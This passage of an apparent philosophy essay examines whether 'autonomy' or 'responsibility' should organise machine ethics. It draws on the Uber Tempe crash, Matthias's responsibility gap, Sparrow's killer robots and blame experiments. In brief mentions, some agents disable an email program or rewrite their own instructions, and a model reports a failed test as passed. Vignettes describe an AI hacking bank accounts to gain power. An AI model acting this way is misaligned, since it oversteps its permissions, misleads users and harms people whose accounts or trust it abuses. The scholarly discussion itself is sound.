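Johnson and Verdicchio also reassure readers that a machine can do only what its programming and parts allow. They mention a Microsoft chatbot that learned racial slurs from Twitter users but could not learn to use internet banking. Such limits are reassuring when a program can only write tweets. *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that disabled its email program. People had set that agent's limits too, but the limits were so wide that knowing them was little help in predicting what it would do.

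Johnson and Verdicchio also do not report any test of whether the word "autonomy" itself misleads people. Experiments in which people blame robots would settle this only if the experimenters also varied what they called the robot. The public may have other reasons, some of them good, to fear powerful machines.

The danger is easier to document among philosophers. Tollon quotes Robert Sparrow's remark, from an article on military robots, that "autonomy and moral responsibility go hand in hand". A reader who applied this to every drone that engineers call autonomous would have to blame a drone for killing civilians at a location a person had programmed into it. Sparrow doesn't make this mistake, since he says he is agnostic about whether machines can be fully autonomous. But whether his remark is true depends on a definition of autonomy that many readers won't have in mind.

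The obvious remedy is to define the word each time. Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) asks developers, journalists and lawmakers to state exactly what they mean when they call a machine autonomous. A drone may be called "autonomous" because it can land on an aircraft carrier by itself. Landing is very different from choosing whom to attack, and the drone may still need an operator to watch it in unusual conditions. Likewise, a policy for driverless cars would be wrong for cars that only park themselves, though people might call both autonomous.

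Funk and Coeckelbergh propose a graded vocabulary that divides tools into six forms, according to whether a person or the tool supplies the energy, the movement and the control. A person supplies all three for a hand axe, while a weaving machine gets its energy from elsewhere and does the routine movements itself. Near the top of the scale is a social robot that notices its user often forgets his door key and starts playing memory games with him. They call this robot's form "technical semi-autonomy" and reserve "autonomy" for a kind of machine that does not exist.

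Definitions like these work well within a single article but less well across a field, because readers bring their own. An ambiguous word like "bank" causes little trouble, because its two meanings rarely come up together. In machine ethics, the two kinds of autonomy come up together constantly, since one of the field's main questions is whether a machine with the first kind could ever have the second. This is a good reason to use a different word for each kind, though the field can still ask the question.

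### The people left out of the picture

Johnson and Verdicchio also criticize what they call sociotechnical blindness, the failure to notice the people and decisions that make an AI system what it is. They distinguish a computational artefact, such as the program in a military drone, from an AI system, which also includes the people who work with the program and the institutions they belong to. Even if the program selects targets and fires by itself, people decide when to launch the drone and under what conditions. A strike counts as an act of war because governments treat it as one. If we describe the drone only as autonomous, we overlook the part these people and institutions play.

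Johnson and Verdicchio's main example is a robot dog that Andreas Matthias described in 2004. The dog learns that galloping saves its battery, gallops round the apartment and injures a small child. Matthias thought that nobody could have foreseen this, so it would be unjust to blame anyone. Johnson and Verdicchio answer that the designers who gave the dog the goal of saving power and the ability to gallop should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles.

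This is a fair reply about the dog, because anyone can see that a fast robot in a home might hit a child. It is less convincing as a general rule, since designers can only guard against dangers they think of. Technology and Society gives a better general answer. When a company releases a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict, people there have decided to release it in that state, and we can ask whether they should have. That depends on how reliable and safe the machine needed to be for its task, which people can judge without understanding every step of its learning.

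It isn't obvious, however, that the word "autonomous" blinds people to the humans behind a machine. Investigators who look for those humans can find them even if they call the car autonomous. The NTSB wrote that the Uber car was in "autonomous mode" and still listed failings at Uber among the contributing factors.

Most people do not read accident reports, though. Someone who reads that an autonomous car killed a woman in Arizona learns nothing about Uber's engineers or the operator. Replacing "autonomous" with "self-driving" leaves them out as well, and "driverless" is worse, because there was a person in the driver's seat. The problem is that the car is the subject of the sentence, and so of the inquiry, whichever adjective is used. Researchers who begin by asking how autonomous a machine is also put the machine at the centre, even if they define the word perfectly. This complaint is therefore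 a stronger reason than ambiguity to choose another organising concept.

Timaite and Castelle warn that companies could also try to avoid legal liability for a product by arguing that it is an agent in its own right, a tactic they call "agency washing". They think courts and legislatures are unlikely to allow this soon, because they would have to recognise AI agents as legal persons. If they did, the defence could protect a company whose agent had emptied a customer's bank account, and the customer would gain nothing by suing the program, which has no money.

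### Preparing a system and running it

Tollon takes another objection from Richard Alterman, who argued in 2000 that we cannot neatly separate a machine's independent work from the work people put into it. Engineers usually distinguish a stage in which they get the system ready from a stage in which it runs by itself. But if the system hits an error as soon as it starts running, the engineers take it back to the first stage, fix the bug and start it again, perhaps many times. Its eventual success depends on both stages, and Alterman concludes that most of the credit belongs to a joint effort by people and machine. Tollon infers that "autonomous", meaning independent of human control, does not describe anything at the level of a system's design.

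The argument is right that engineers deserve much of the credit if a driving system finally learns to recognise someone crossing mid-block. But independence during a task is separate from credit for the ability to do it. If a pupil fails a piano exam and passes after more lessons, her teacher can claim some of the credit, but she still played the piece unaided.

Johnson and Verdicchio's own definition of autonomy uses this difference. They consider a machine autonomous to the extent that conditions in its surroundings determine its course of action while it runs, without human intervention. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no help while it runs, but they do not count it as autonomous because its programmer has fixed every step in advance. They compare it with a program that buys shares in the best available company, based on data that arrive while it runs. If two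 companies tie for first place, one version of this program asks its user to choose. A version that instead picks the older company or the first in alphabetical order is more autonomous.

Under the definition, "autonomous" refers to a stretch of running time without human decisions. The Uber car's last drive included such a stretch, however much engineers had worked on the software beforehand. Alterman's point is harder to answer when the stages overlap. If a company's staff watched a car remotely and corrected it every few seconds, or altered its software during the journey, we could not say when the preparation ended.

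Tollon argues that if the engineering sense refers to nothing, Johnson need not worry that people will confuse it with the moral sense. But words that refer to nothing can still do great harm, as "witch" did to women whose neighbours called them that. Tollon does allow that "autonomous" may fit our descriptions of finished systems, and that future machines may set their own goals and update their own programs.

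### Agency as a status

Timaite and Castelle object more fundamentally to looking for such properties inside a machine. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people confer on one another, and sometimes on things, in particular situations, and that it always involves accountability. In their view, an agent is someone others can praise, blame and ask for reasons, and who has rights and duties towards them.

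Timaite and Castelle compare this with six definitions of an agent that AI researchers published between 1993 and 1997. All six include some control over behaviour and some ability to work towards a goal. Only Castelfranchi's includes any part of accountability, because he expects an agent to return another agent's favour. They think that today's AI companies have inherited the other five researchers' mistake of leaving accountability out, and that it makes no sense to say that a model's agency is "increasing", as if it were a quantity in the model.

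As a test, Timaite and Castelle suggest asking users whether they would give an AI agent a gift and expect one in return. They also ask what the point of blaming an agent would be, since the models of 2025 did not go on learning from experience. Blame might have more of a point for the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, which could rewrite their own instructions, so an owner's complaint might change what they did next. The question about gifts is still odd when applied to these agents, as Timaite and Castelle intended.

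Driverless cars show both the strength and the limit of Timaite and Castelle's view. California has given companies permission to run these cars and has also withdrawn it. The permission is a status, which the state can remove without changing the cars. But a car's ability to recognise a pedestrian at night does not depend on what anyone thinks of the car, and a sensible regulator would want to know about that ability before issuing a licence. Timaite and Castelle leave room for such facts in what they call flexibility, which covers what an agent can control, plan and foresee. Flexibility looks very much like the kind of property that they criticise other researchers for measuring.

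They are also too quick to dismiss research on whether language models deceive people. They say that researchers who prompt a model to pursue a goal and then study its deceptions are already treating it as an agent, so it is an agent only for those researchers. Yet a model that reports that a failed test passed can mislead a user even if he regards the model as a calculator.

Their theory shows that facts about how a machine behaves unsupervised cannot determine who has to answer for it. People settle that by law, contract or custom, and they could settle it differently for two identical machines. But the theory does not show that we can do without those facts.

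### The free will problem

Johnson's claim that only human beings act freely faces another objection. Her 2006 article calls human decision-making mysterious and says that causes do not fully determine it. Tollon replies that this commits her to libertarianism (about free will, not politics), which is a controversial view. Libertarians hold that nobody could act freely if earlier events and the laws of nature fixed everything we do, but that they do not fix everything, so we can act freely. Many philosophers disagree. Compatibilists think that people can be free and responsible even if every decision has a sufficient cause, while some sceptics think that nobody is ever free in the way that blame requires. If researchers in machine ethics must settle this dispute before they can say whether a car is a moral agent, they are unlikely to have an answer soon.

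Tollon is right that Johnson assumes more than her argument needs. She could rely on the claim that computers have no mental states, which doesn't depend on whether human choices have causes. Or she could adopt Hakli and Mäkelä's argument about built-in values, which a compatibilist can accept.

Other accounts of moral autonomy avoid the difficulty. Tollon lists several, such as acting according to one's own aims or acting free from coercion and manipulation. Frankfurt's addict lacks autonomy because he disowns his craving, regardless of whether physics determined it. The objection is therefore much stronger against Johnson's definition than against autonomy itself.

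Tollon also uses his drone example to argue that we should distinguish autonomy from responsibility. The drone flies to its target by itself, but nobody would hold it responsible for striking the wrong place. Johnson would agree, because the drone has only engineering autonomy, and she has never claimed that this makes anything responsible. A counterexample to her view would have to be a being that has moral autonomy but is not responsible.

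The objection also counts against replacing autonomy with responsibility. Philosophers argue about free will largely because they want to know whether people deserve praise and blame. If researchers drop "autonomy" and ask who is to blame instead, they will face the same dispute. It would be easier to avoid with a concept that does not depend on blame, such as the power to stop a machine or the harm it does.

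### Moral machines or safe ones

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argued in 2019 that engineers have no good reason to build artificial moral agents, which they define as robots that reason, without real-time human input, about moral matters beyond safety and security. They recommend making machines safe instead. Formosa and Ryan answer them point by point in *Making Moral Machines*. The dispute is relevant here, though it isn't about the word "autonomy", because autonomy leads the field to ask how much moral reasoning a machine should do for itself. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think this is the wrong thing to work on.

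One of their simple examples is a lift door, which can crush someone. A sensor can prevent this without giving the door moral reasoning. Almost any machine can hurt somebody, so if every machine that could do harm needed moral reasoning, even toasters would need it. For more complicated machines, they suggest limiting where the machine can act. Nobody can predict AlphaGo's next move, but this is not a moral problem because the program can only play the board game Go.

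Robbins later called this approach envelopment. His model is a dishwasher, which does the whole job inside a box, whereas a humanoid robot washing dishes at the sink might hit someone with its arm. To envelop a self-driving car, we would need special zones with clear markings and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this would keep the cars off most roads and leave those roads to human drivers, whom they expect to be more dangerous. A car might also break down inside the zone, or an animal might get in.

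Formosa and Ryan agree about toasters. They think that a machine needs more than safety in three kinds of case, when it cannot simply pass the decision to a person:

- Someone will come to harm if it does nothing. A safe robot will not push you into a river, but it will not try to pull you out either.
- It has to choose between people. A robot nurse may have one dose of a medicine and two patients who need it.
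- Safety conflicts with something else that matters. The safest course for a patient may be to take every pill, but she has a right to refuse.

These cases show that someone has to make a moral choice, but not that the machine has to make it. Formosa and Ryan describe a simple car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and steers towards the lane with fewer. They regard the car as a basic artificial moral agent because it represents an ethical rule and applies it in new situations. But its engineers chose the rule, and the car only applies it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept the same car as a machine with a well-chosen safety rule. The dispute is about more than terminology only when a machine has to weigh considerations in ways that its designers did not settle beforehand, as the robot nurse might if its two patients differed in age, pain and chances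 of recovery.

The Tempe crash supports van Wynsberghe and Robbins. Uber's software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so a car programmed to steer towards the lane with fewer pedestrians would have counted none in either lane. She needed a car that recognised her sooner or braked harder for something it could not identify. Uber had also only partly achieved envelopment, because it mapped the roads but did not keep people from walking across them.

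It is harder to show that research on moral machines takes money or effort away from work on safety. Formosa and Ryan discuss a similar worry, that the money would do more good in hospitals or schools, and reply that we can pay for both and that no other field has to prove it is the best use of its funds. They add that building moral machines may teach us something about ethics. Michael and Susan Anderson, for instance, claim that their program found a previously unstated principle in the judgements of medical ethicists. Formosa and Ryan give no figures for how researchers divide their time, and without them we can't tell whether work on moral machines comes at the expense of safety.

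The complaint about priorities does not depend on such figures, because even a field with unlimited money has to decide what to ask first about a new machine. If researchers first ask whether the machine can reason morally, they may take a long time to ask whether it can recognize a woman with a bicycle, which was the question that mattered in Tempe.

### Whether another word would help

If critics drop the word "autonomous", they should replace it with something, because it marks a real difference between machines. Johnson and Verdicchio illustrate this with two ways of watering gardens. The owners of a watering system on a timer know when the water will come on, and they have to turn it off when it rains. The owners of a robot that measures the soil and visits every garden in the area don't have to do this, but they can't say which garden it is in at any given moment. People watch a machine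 less when it needs less supervision, so they know less about what it will do next.

Formosa and Ryan compare an ordinary bomb, which will explode unless it is faulty, with a weapon that does not attack if it detects a child. The second may be the better weapon, but a soldier cannot be as sure of what it will do. Anyone deciding whether to use it needs some way to express that difference in predictability.

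"Autonomous" is a poor term because it combines two properties, lack of supervision and unpredictability, that don't always occur together. A street lamp on a timer works predictably for years without supervision, whereas a dog on a lead is constantly supervised and may still lunge at a cat. Predictability also depends on who is predicting. An engineer who knew Uber's code could have predicted the one-second delay, but an operator who didn't know about it could not have. It would be more useful to state separately how long a machine runs without anyone checking it and what its users can foresee.

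"Independent" is the most obvious substitute for "autonomous". Tollon suggests asking how a machine's behaviour might be independent of its designers. The word has no Kantian history, so readers are less likely to think that an independent car makes its own moral laws. It also raises the question "independent of whom?", which is half of Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula. In ordinary driving, the Uber car was independent of the operator's hands but still depended on her attention.

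But "independent" is also a word of praise for people, as in "an independent thinker", and a company could market an "independent" agent as easily as an autonomous one. The word also doesn't indicate who set the machine's limits. Timaite and Castelle describe similar substitutions. Some researchers now say "autonomy" where they might have said "agency", partly to avoid arguments about intentions, and OpenAI has written about the "agenticness" of its systems. Neither term made it clearer who would answer for the system's mistakes.

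A different word or a careful definition would resolve the confusion between the two senses of autonomy and the difficulty about free will. To answer Alterman's objection, we would also have to say which task we mean and over what period the machine did it alone. We could do all of this and still keep autonomy as the organising concept.

The complaints about hidden people and misplaced effort would apply even if everyone in the field used "independent" in the same way. Researchers could agree that the Uber car drove independently for 19 minutes and then ask how independent the next model would be. To learn why supervisors rarely reviewed the videos of operators at work, or why Volvo's emergency braking was off, they would have to start with a question about something other than the car.

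## Responsibility as the organising concept

Researchers who put responsibility first would start by asking who had to make the car safe, who must explain what it did, and who deserves blame or owes compensation. But some philosophers think that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what certain machines do.

### Learning machines and blame

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave its name to cases in which a machine causes harm and we cannot fairly hold any person responsible.

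He starts with ordinary machines, whose manufacturers describe in a manual what they will do. An operator who switches one on accepts responsibility for it as long as it behaves as described. Someone who burns down his own house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode. In both cases, responsibility falls on whoever had control.

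Machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement. Matthias describes lifts in an office tower that adapt to traffic by trial and error. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, they learn to wait there when idle, and afterwards they have to unlearn this. Suppose such a lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour and she misses a meeting, which loses her firm money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted this wait. It also could not have removed all such errors beforehand, because the lifts learn by making them.

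| Step in the argument | Notion of autonomy it relies on |
|---|---|
| 1. We can fairly hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she knows the relevant facts and has enough control over it. | The person's own, since she must be able to choose freely |
| 2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on. | Engineering autonomy, combined with learning |
| 3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot predict or control what it does in a particular case. | Engineering autonomy, since nobody is directing it at the time |
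| 4. So it can cause harm for which we cannot fairly hold any of them responsible. | Nothing further |

Matthias adds that we will not give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Step 3 moves too quickly from prediction to control. The lift's manufacturer cannot foresee each wait, but it could prevent very long ones by adding a rule that any call older than five minutes takes priority. Matthias grants in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point, although it is the main one for critics who would judge the decision to release a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises his view as holding that the less people can control or intervene in what a technology does, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it.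 This makes responsibility a matter of degree, which is easier to accept than a gap that excuses everyone completely.

### Sparrow's argument about weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines a pilotless aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because it has malfunctioned or mistaken its target. If a human pilot had done this, we would try him for a war crime.

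| Step in the argument | Notion of autonomy it relies on |
|---|---|
| 1. A war is just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. | None |
| 2. Programmers cannot foresee or control the choices of a weapon that learns from experience, so we cannot fairly blame them unless they were negligent. | The weapon makes its own choices |
| 3. A commander's orders influence such a weapon but do not determine what it attacks, so we cannot fairly blame the commander. | The weapon chooses its own targets |
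| 4. We cannot blame the weapon, because it cannot suffer and so we cannot punish it. | The weapon lacks full moral autonomy |
| 5. Nobody can fairly answer for the deaths, so it is wrong to use the weapon. | Nothing further |

Sparrow bases step 1 on respect. He thinks that if nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, we treat them like vermin. Blaming the commander anyway would wrong the commander.

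Sparrow admits that unpredictability alone would not excuse an officer, since someone who orders long-range artillery fire must answer for shells that land off target. Step 3 therefore needs a weapon that really chooses, which takes more than engineering autonomy, but step 4 would fail if the weapon had full moral autonomy. Sparrow compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who makes decisions but does not fully understand what is wrong with them. He leaves open what it means for a weapon to be able to choose otherwise, and calls this "somewhat mysterious". Steps 2 and 3 depend on this ability, so the argument is only as strong as our reasons to think that a machine could have it without also being a proper object of blame. Sparrow acknowledges that the weapons of 2007 did not have it.

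### Tolerable risk

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, turn the comparison with child soldiers against Sparrow. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted and armed children, and nobody doubts that he is responsible for the people they killed. It is also negligent to give a learner the keys to a car and let her drive off alone. In Simpson and Müller's view, a nearly competent agent leaves a responsibility gap only if nobody set it to work, and armies deploy their robots on purpose. They accept that there was a gap in 1993, when two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler in Britain, assuming that the boys' parents could not have foreseen it.

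Simpson and Müller think that robots could kill civilians without anybody being to blame, for the same reason that a bridge can. Engineers and officials decide how reliable a bridge must be by weighing its cost and usefulness against the harm its failure would cause and who would suffer it. Simpson and Müller call this required reliability the bridge's tolerance level. If the bridge falls because a driver took a seven-tonne lorry over it despite a five-tonne limit, the driver is responsible. If it falls because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it falls in a once-in-300-years flood that nobody was required to build for, nobody is to blame.

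A robot might meet the required standard and still attack one civilian for every hundred combatants. Simpson and Müller would permit this only if enemy civilians face less risk of unjust death than they would from an all-human army, and if that risk is as low as the technology allows.

They test the first condition with arithmetic partly taken from the philosopher James Lenman. If each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, we expect 40 deaths.

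| Policy | Expected deaths | Who gains and who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Halve everyone's risk | 20 | All gain equally |
| Cut the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people and raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 | A million people face five times the danger |
| Remove the risk for half the people and halve it for the rest | 10 | All gain, some more than others |

The second policy saves more lives than the first but uses a million people to protect the others. Simpson and Müller think that robots meeting their condition would resemble the third, because soldiers on one side would face no danger and civilians on the other side would face less than before.

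This is a good reply to the claim that every accidental killing by a robot must be somebody's crime. But the reply compares the risks within a war that is happening anyway. A government that no longer has to risk its own soldiers may go to war more often, so foreign civilians could be worse off even if each war were safer for them. Simpson and Müller also concede that it is hard to say whether robots would lower the risk.

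Sparrow could object that a blameless killing still leaves nobody to answer the victim's family. Simpson and Müller can reply with their distinction between blame and responsibility. A company that sells a useful malaria drug, knowing that it makes a few patients hallucinate, may owe those patients compensation even though it did nothing wrong. A government could likewise tell the family which people set the standard for its robots, explain why they set it, and pay for the family's loss.

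Köhler, Roughley and Sauer in 2017, and Tigard in 2020, also denied that AI creates a real responsibility gap, arguing that our existing ways of holding people responsible still apply. For example, a dog owner is answerable for letting the dog run loose even if they couldn't predict which child it would bite. This argument works best when there is one owner. If a car's software, sensors and safety rules come from different organisations, we may agree that somebody is answerable without knowing who, or for what.

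### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that the dispute has treated several problems as one.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How AI can leave a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing | Nobody could individually predict or prevent an avoidable crash |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | A doctor cannot tell a patient why she made a diagnosis |
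| Public accountability | Officials explaining their actions to the public | An agency relies on a private firm's software, which is harder to scrutinise |
| Active responsibility | Working to prevent harm and promote shared values | Engineers consider only the technical benefits |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that Matthias and Sparrow dealt only with the gap in culpability, and that machine learning is only one of its causes. Another is the number of parties involved. A driver may share control of a car with one company's software, which uses components from two other companies and data from thousands of other drivers. One agency regulates the roads and another issues the driver's licence. Each party may contribute to a crash and have a reasonable excuse. Large bureaucracies produced the same difficulty long before machines could learn. In a footnote, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say they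 avoid focusing on "autonomous systems" partly because arguments about machine autonomy do not help to clarify responsibility gaps.

They expect culpability gaps to do harm. People who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and an angry public may look for a scapegoat. They do not measure these effects when they set out the gap, but the first two are at least familiar from other badly regulated trades.

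A reply to one part of the problem may not answer another. Even if Simpson and Müller are right that nobody is to blame for a permissible malfunction, the doctor would still have nothing to tell her patient. "Gap" is a misleading name for the last row of the table. Engineers who ignore the dangers of their product have a duty and fail to carry it out, whereas the word suggests that nobody has the duty. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further, calling the current concept defective and proposing to replace it with "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". At the very least, we should distinguish cases in which we don't know who is responsible from cases in which nobody is. After a crash, better records could solve only the first problem.

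### Three proposals for research

Merel Noorman, who wrote with Johnson about the kinds of agency, proposed in 2014 that researchers study responsibility practices, the established ways people in a particular setting understand and assign responsibility. She argued that new technology does not by itself remove responsibility. The people involved negotiate what the technology should do and who will answer for it, as members of the US armed forces did when they adopted drones. On this view, a responsibility gap may be a sign that people have not finished negotiating.

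Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, list Noorman among several writers who let people take on responsibility for a machine by agreement. They see a difficulty if the machine is a moral agent that deserves blame. If I promise to take the blame for your theft, you still deserve it. This difficulty does not arise for an ordinary drone, which deserves no blame, but unequal power between negotiators creates another. An employer may persuade an operator to accept responsibility for things that she can't prevent. Researchers who study responsibility practices would therefore also have to ask whether the result is fair.

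In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) proposes that designers supplement the three properties Floridi and Sanders looked for in an agent (autonomy, interactivity and adaptability) with accountability, responsibility and transparency. Accountability requires that we can derive an account of a decision from the system's algorithms and data, responsibility requires a clear chain from the decision to the system's users, owners and makers, and transparency requires that we can inspect how the system works.

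Dignum also describes four ways to handle a moral decision, such as a self-driving car's choice between hitting one person and hitting another. A human supervisor could decide, or planners could build the roads so that the choice never arises. The car could also reason about the choice itself, or choose at random. She argues that random choice rules out both accountability and responsibility, and that a learning system that cannot explain its choice is responsible but not accountable.

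She uses "responsible" here only in the causal sense, meaning that the machine caused the outcome. The word is risky in a design guide, because a company could quote it to shift attention from its engineers to its product. People also remain responsible when a machine chooses at random. An engineer who programs a car to toss a coin has made a decision she can defend or regret, just like an engineer who programs it to protect the passenger.

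Behdadi and Munthe propose the largest change. They reviewed the debate about artificial moral agents and concluded that participants use so many concepts of moral agency that they are often not discussing the same thing, and that the debate gives little help to anyone deciding how to treat a machine. They want researchers to stop asking what makes something a moral agent and ask instead how far machines should enter human practices that normally presuppose moral agency and responsibility.

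A hospital committee might consider this question about a program that decides which patients can go home. Doctors who make such decisions explain them to patients, apologise for mistakes and can lose their licences. The program might help explain its decisions, but an apology from it would mean little, and it has no licence to lose. The hospital could let it make recommendations and require a doctor to sign them, without the committee having to decide whether the program was a moral agent.

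Behdadi and Munthe warn of a demarcation problem. A test strict enough to keep machines out of a practice may also exclude some people who belong in it, and relaxing the test to include all those people may admit machines that do not belong. For example, a hospital that required its decision-makers to feel remorse might have to dismiss a conscientious doctor who never feels it.

They also suggest that it would be better to treat some machines as moral agents by mistake than to exclude a real one. But if people mistakenly treat a program as responsible for a decision, the company behind it may stop answering for that decision. Timaite and Castelle call this danger agency washing.

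| Proposal | First question about the hospital's program | Research it puts first |
|---|---|---|
| Noorman | Whom do staff and patients expect to answer for its mistakes? | Studies of how organisations assign and renegotiate duties |
| Dignum | Can we trace its decisions to data, values and people? | Methods for building values into systems and inspecting the result |
| Behdadi and Munthe | Which parts of medical practice should it take part in? | Ethical argument about the benefits and dangers of including it |

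### Experiments on causality and blame

All three proposals depend on how people hold one another responsible when a machine is involved. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied this in five online experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which a person and an AI both contributed to hacking bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each had caused the losses and how much blame each deserved. They also rated how well each could have foreseen the losses, and how likely the losses would have been if each had not contributed.

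In the first experiment, 50 people read about a user who asks an AI to make money. The AI decides by itself to hack accounts. On average, participants rated the AI 80 for causality and the user 42.

The second experiment varied the AI's autonomy. Carro and Lagnado recruited 159 people and gave each of them one of three stories. The effect size d is the average difference between a participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

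| Who decided what | Causality: AI and user | d | Blame: AI and user | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose to make money by hacking | 62 and 82 | 0.52 | 47 and 87 | 0.96 |
| User chose to make money; AI chose hacking | 80 and 51 | 0.69 | 74 and 50 | 0.48 |
| AI chose both, in order to gain power | 78 and 48 | 0.58 | 73 and 49 | 0.44 |

Carro and Lagnado attribute the change to autonomy, but the user asked for a crime only in the first story. The third story gave the AI still more autonomy while keeping the user innocent, and the AI's causality rating did not change significantly. Participants may therefore have responded much more to what the user asked for than to how much the AI decided for itself.

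The third experiment, with 160 people, swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person obeyed, participants still blamed the person more, at 87 against 57 for the AI (d = 0.73). When the AI asked only for money and the person thought of hacking, they rated the person's blame at 94 and the AI's at 25 (d = 1.80). An AI that made the same decision in the second experiment was rated 74, so people blamed it heavily, but less than they blamed a human for the same choice.

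The last two experiments, with 160 people each, added other parties to the scenario. In one, Carro and Lagnado introduced a developer. When the developer had skipped security tests and the user had asked only for money, participants saw the developer and the AI as causes to about the same degree, but blamed the AI more. Ratings of the user fell, while those of the AI hardly changed.

In the final experiment, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. As in the second experiment, the user asked only for money, but participants rated the user's causality at 25, compared with 51 from the earlier group, and the user's blame at 28, compared with 50. This is some evidence for the complaint that a description centred on the machine can hide the people behind it, since describing the software in more detail roughly halved the user's apparent part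 in the harm.

The results come from one fictional crime and describe how people assign blame, which may differ from how they should. The reported group sizes also do not always add up. In the second experiment they total 162, three more than the number recruited. Such errors are too small to explain the large differences, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

Carro and Lagnado summarise earlier results, which vary with the setting. Mei and colleagues found in 2025 that people blamed automated vehicles more than the humans involved. Qiao and colleagues found in the same year that people judged humans and AI systems in healthcare about equally. Stuart and Kneer reported in 2021 that people blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same farming decision. A designer could not safely assume that users will always blame the machine or always blame the person.

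### Who answered for the crash in Tempe

Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken over the case, announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

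It was hard to hold people responsible in the Uber case because many had contributed, most of them in ways that are hard to prosecute. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a particular crime, and many small acts of carelessness within a company may not amount to one. This was not the responsibility gap that Matthias described, because the car apparently did not learn on the road and Uber's engineers had written the one-second delay themselves.

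Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility, which together apply to more of these people. The operator's plea settled a question of culpability. Uber's managers, who merged two jobs into one, and its supervisors, who seldom watched the videos, failed in active responsibility. As a matter of public accountability, Arizona's officials owed an explanation of why they had allowed the tests with so little oversight. They might also deserve blame if Simpson and Müller's view that public authorities must regulate dangerous robots extends to test cars. Uber did better on moral accountability, since it could tell investigators why the delay existed.

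It may have been fair to convict the operator, who was streaming television instead of watching the road. But her conviction did not make the next test car safer, whereas reviewing the videos might have prevented the crash. Researchers who put responsibility first would have to treat the verdict as one of several answers to the question of who was responsible, or they would routinely blame whoever sat closest to the machine.

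In 2026 an Australian hearing considered an OpenAI agent's access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Nobody can usefully punish or shame an agent, so the people who built it, ran it or protected the portal have to answer questions about such access.

### Harm with nobody at fault

Some harms are nobody's fault. Matthias mentions a program that learns to recognise lung cancer in images of cells, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. Suppose the program wrongly diagnoses a healthy farmer with cancer, and he sells his land to pay for treatment. If the designers struck the right balance and warned the clinic of the program's limits, neither they nor the clinic need have done anything wrong, even though the farmer has lost his land.

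Defenders of responsibility can reply that the concept covers more than blame. Somebody should have the duty to arrange a second test before treatment begins, and somebody should compensate patients harmed by a false alarm. This reply is right, and responsibility therefore remains useful when nobody is at fault.

The number of false alarms worth accepting to catch one more cancer depends on what a false alarm does to a patient, what a missed cancer does, and which patients bear each risk. We cannot work out that number from anyone's duties. We can make a health ministry responsible for choosing it, but the ministry will need to know these things to choose well. Simpson and Müller similarly argue that the crucial moral question about robotic weapons is whether they redistribute risk fairly, and that responsibility comes second.

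### Whether responsibility brings autonomy back

A critic could also object that responsibility depends on autonomy and so cannot replace it. We excuse small children because they cannot yet govern themselves, and Matthias holds that a responsible person must be able to choose freely. Oimann and Tollon point out in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the debate about gaps repeats an older one about the role of reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, in responsibility. Anyone who thinks blame is essentially resentment has to say what makes a being an appropriate target for it, and self-government is an obvious candidate.

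The objection is correct about people, but it is not a serious problem in their case. Critics of the word "autonomous" complained about its use for machines, and nobody is likely to confuse a person's moral autonomy with a lift's autonomy. Matthias also argues that the practical problem of assigning responsibility stays the same however philosophers settle the dispute about determinism.

Only some arguments about responsibility for machines depend on the machine being autonomous. Matthias's case of the lift would work without the word "autonomous", because he needs only that the manufacturer could not predict or prevent the long wait. Sparrow's argument would fail without it, because he needs a weapon that makes its own choices.

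We would also need the concept of autonomy again if we considered blaming the machines themselves. Matthias (2009), in *From coder to creator*, tried to avoid this by proposing five criteria for a purely legal responsibility that would not depend on solving the mind-body problem. A legislature could adopt such criteria for convenience, as it does when it lets people sue a company. But a victim could not use legal criteria to decide whether the machine deserved its punishment, because that depends on its capacity to govern itself.

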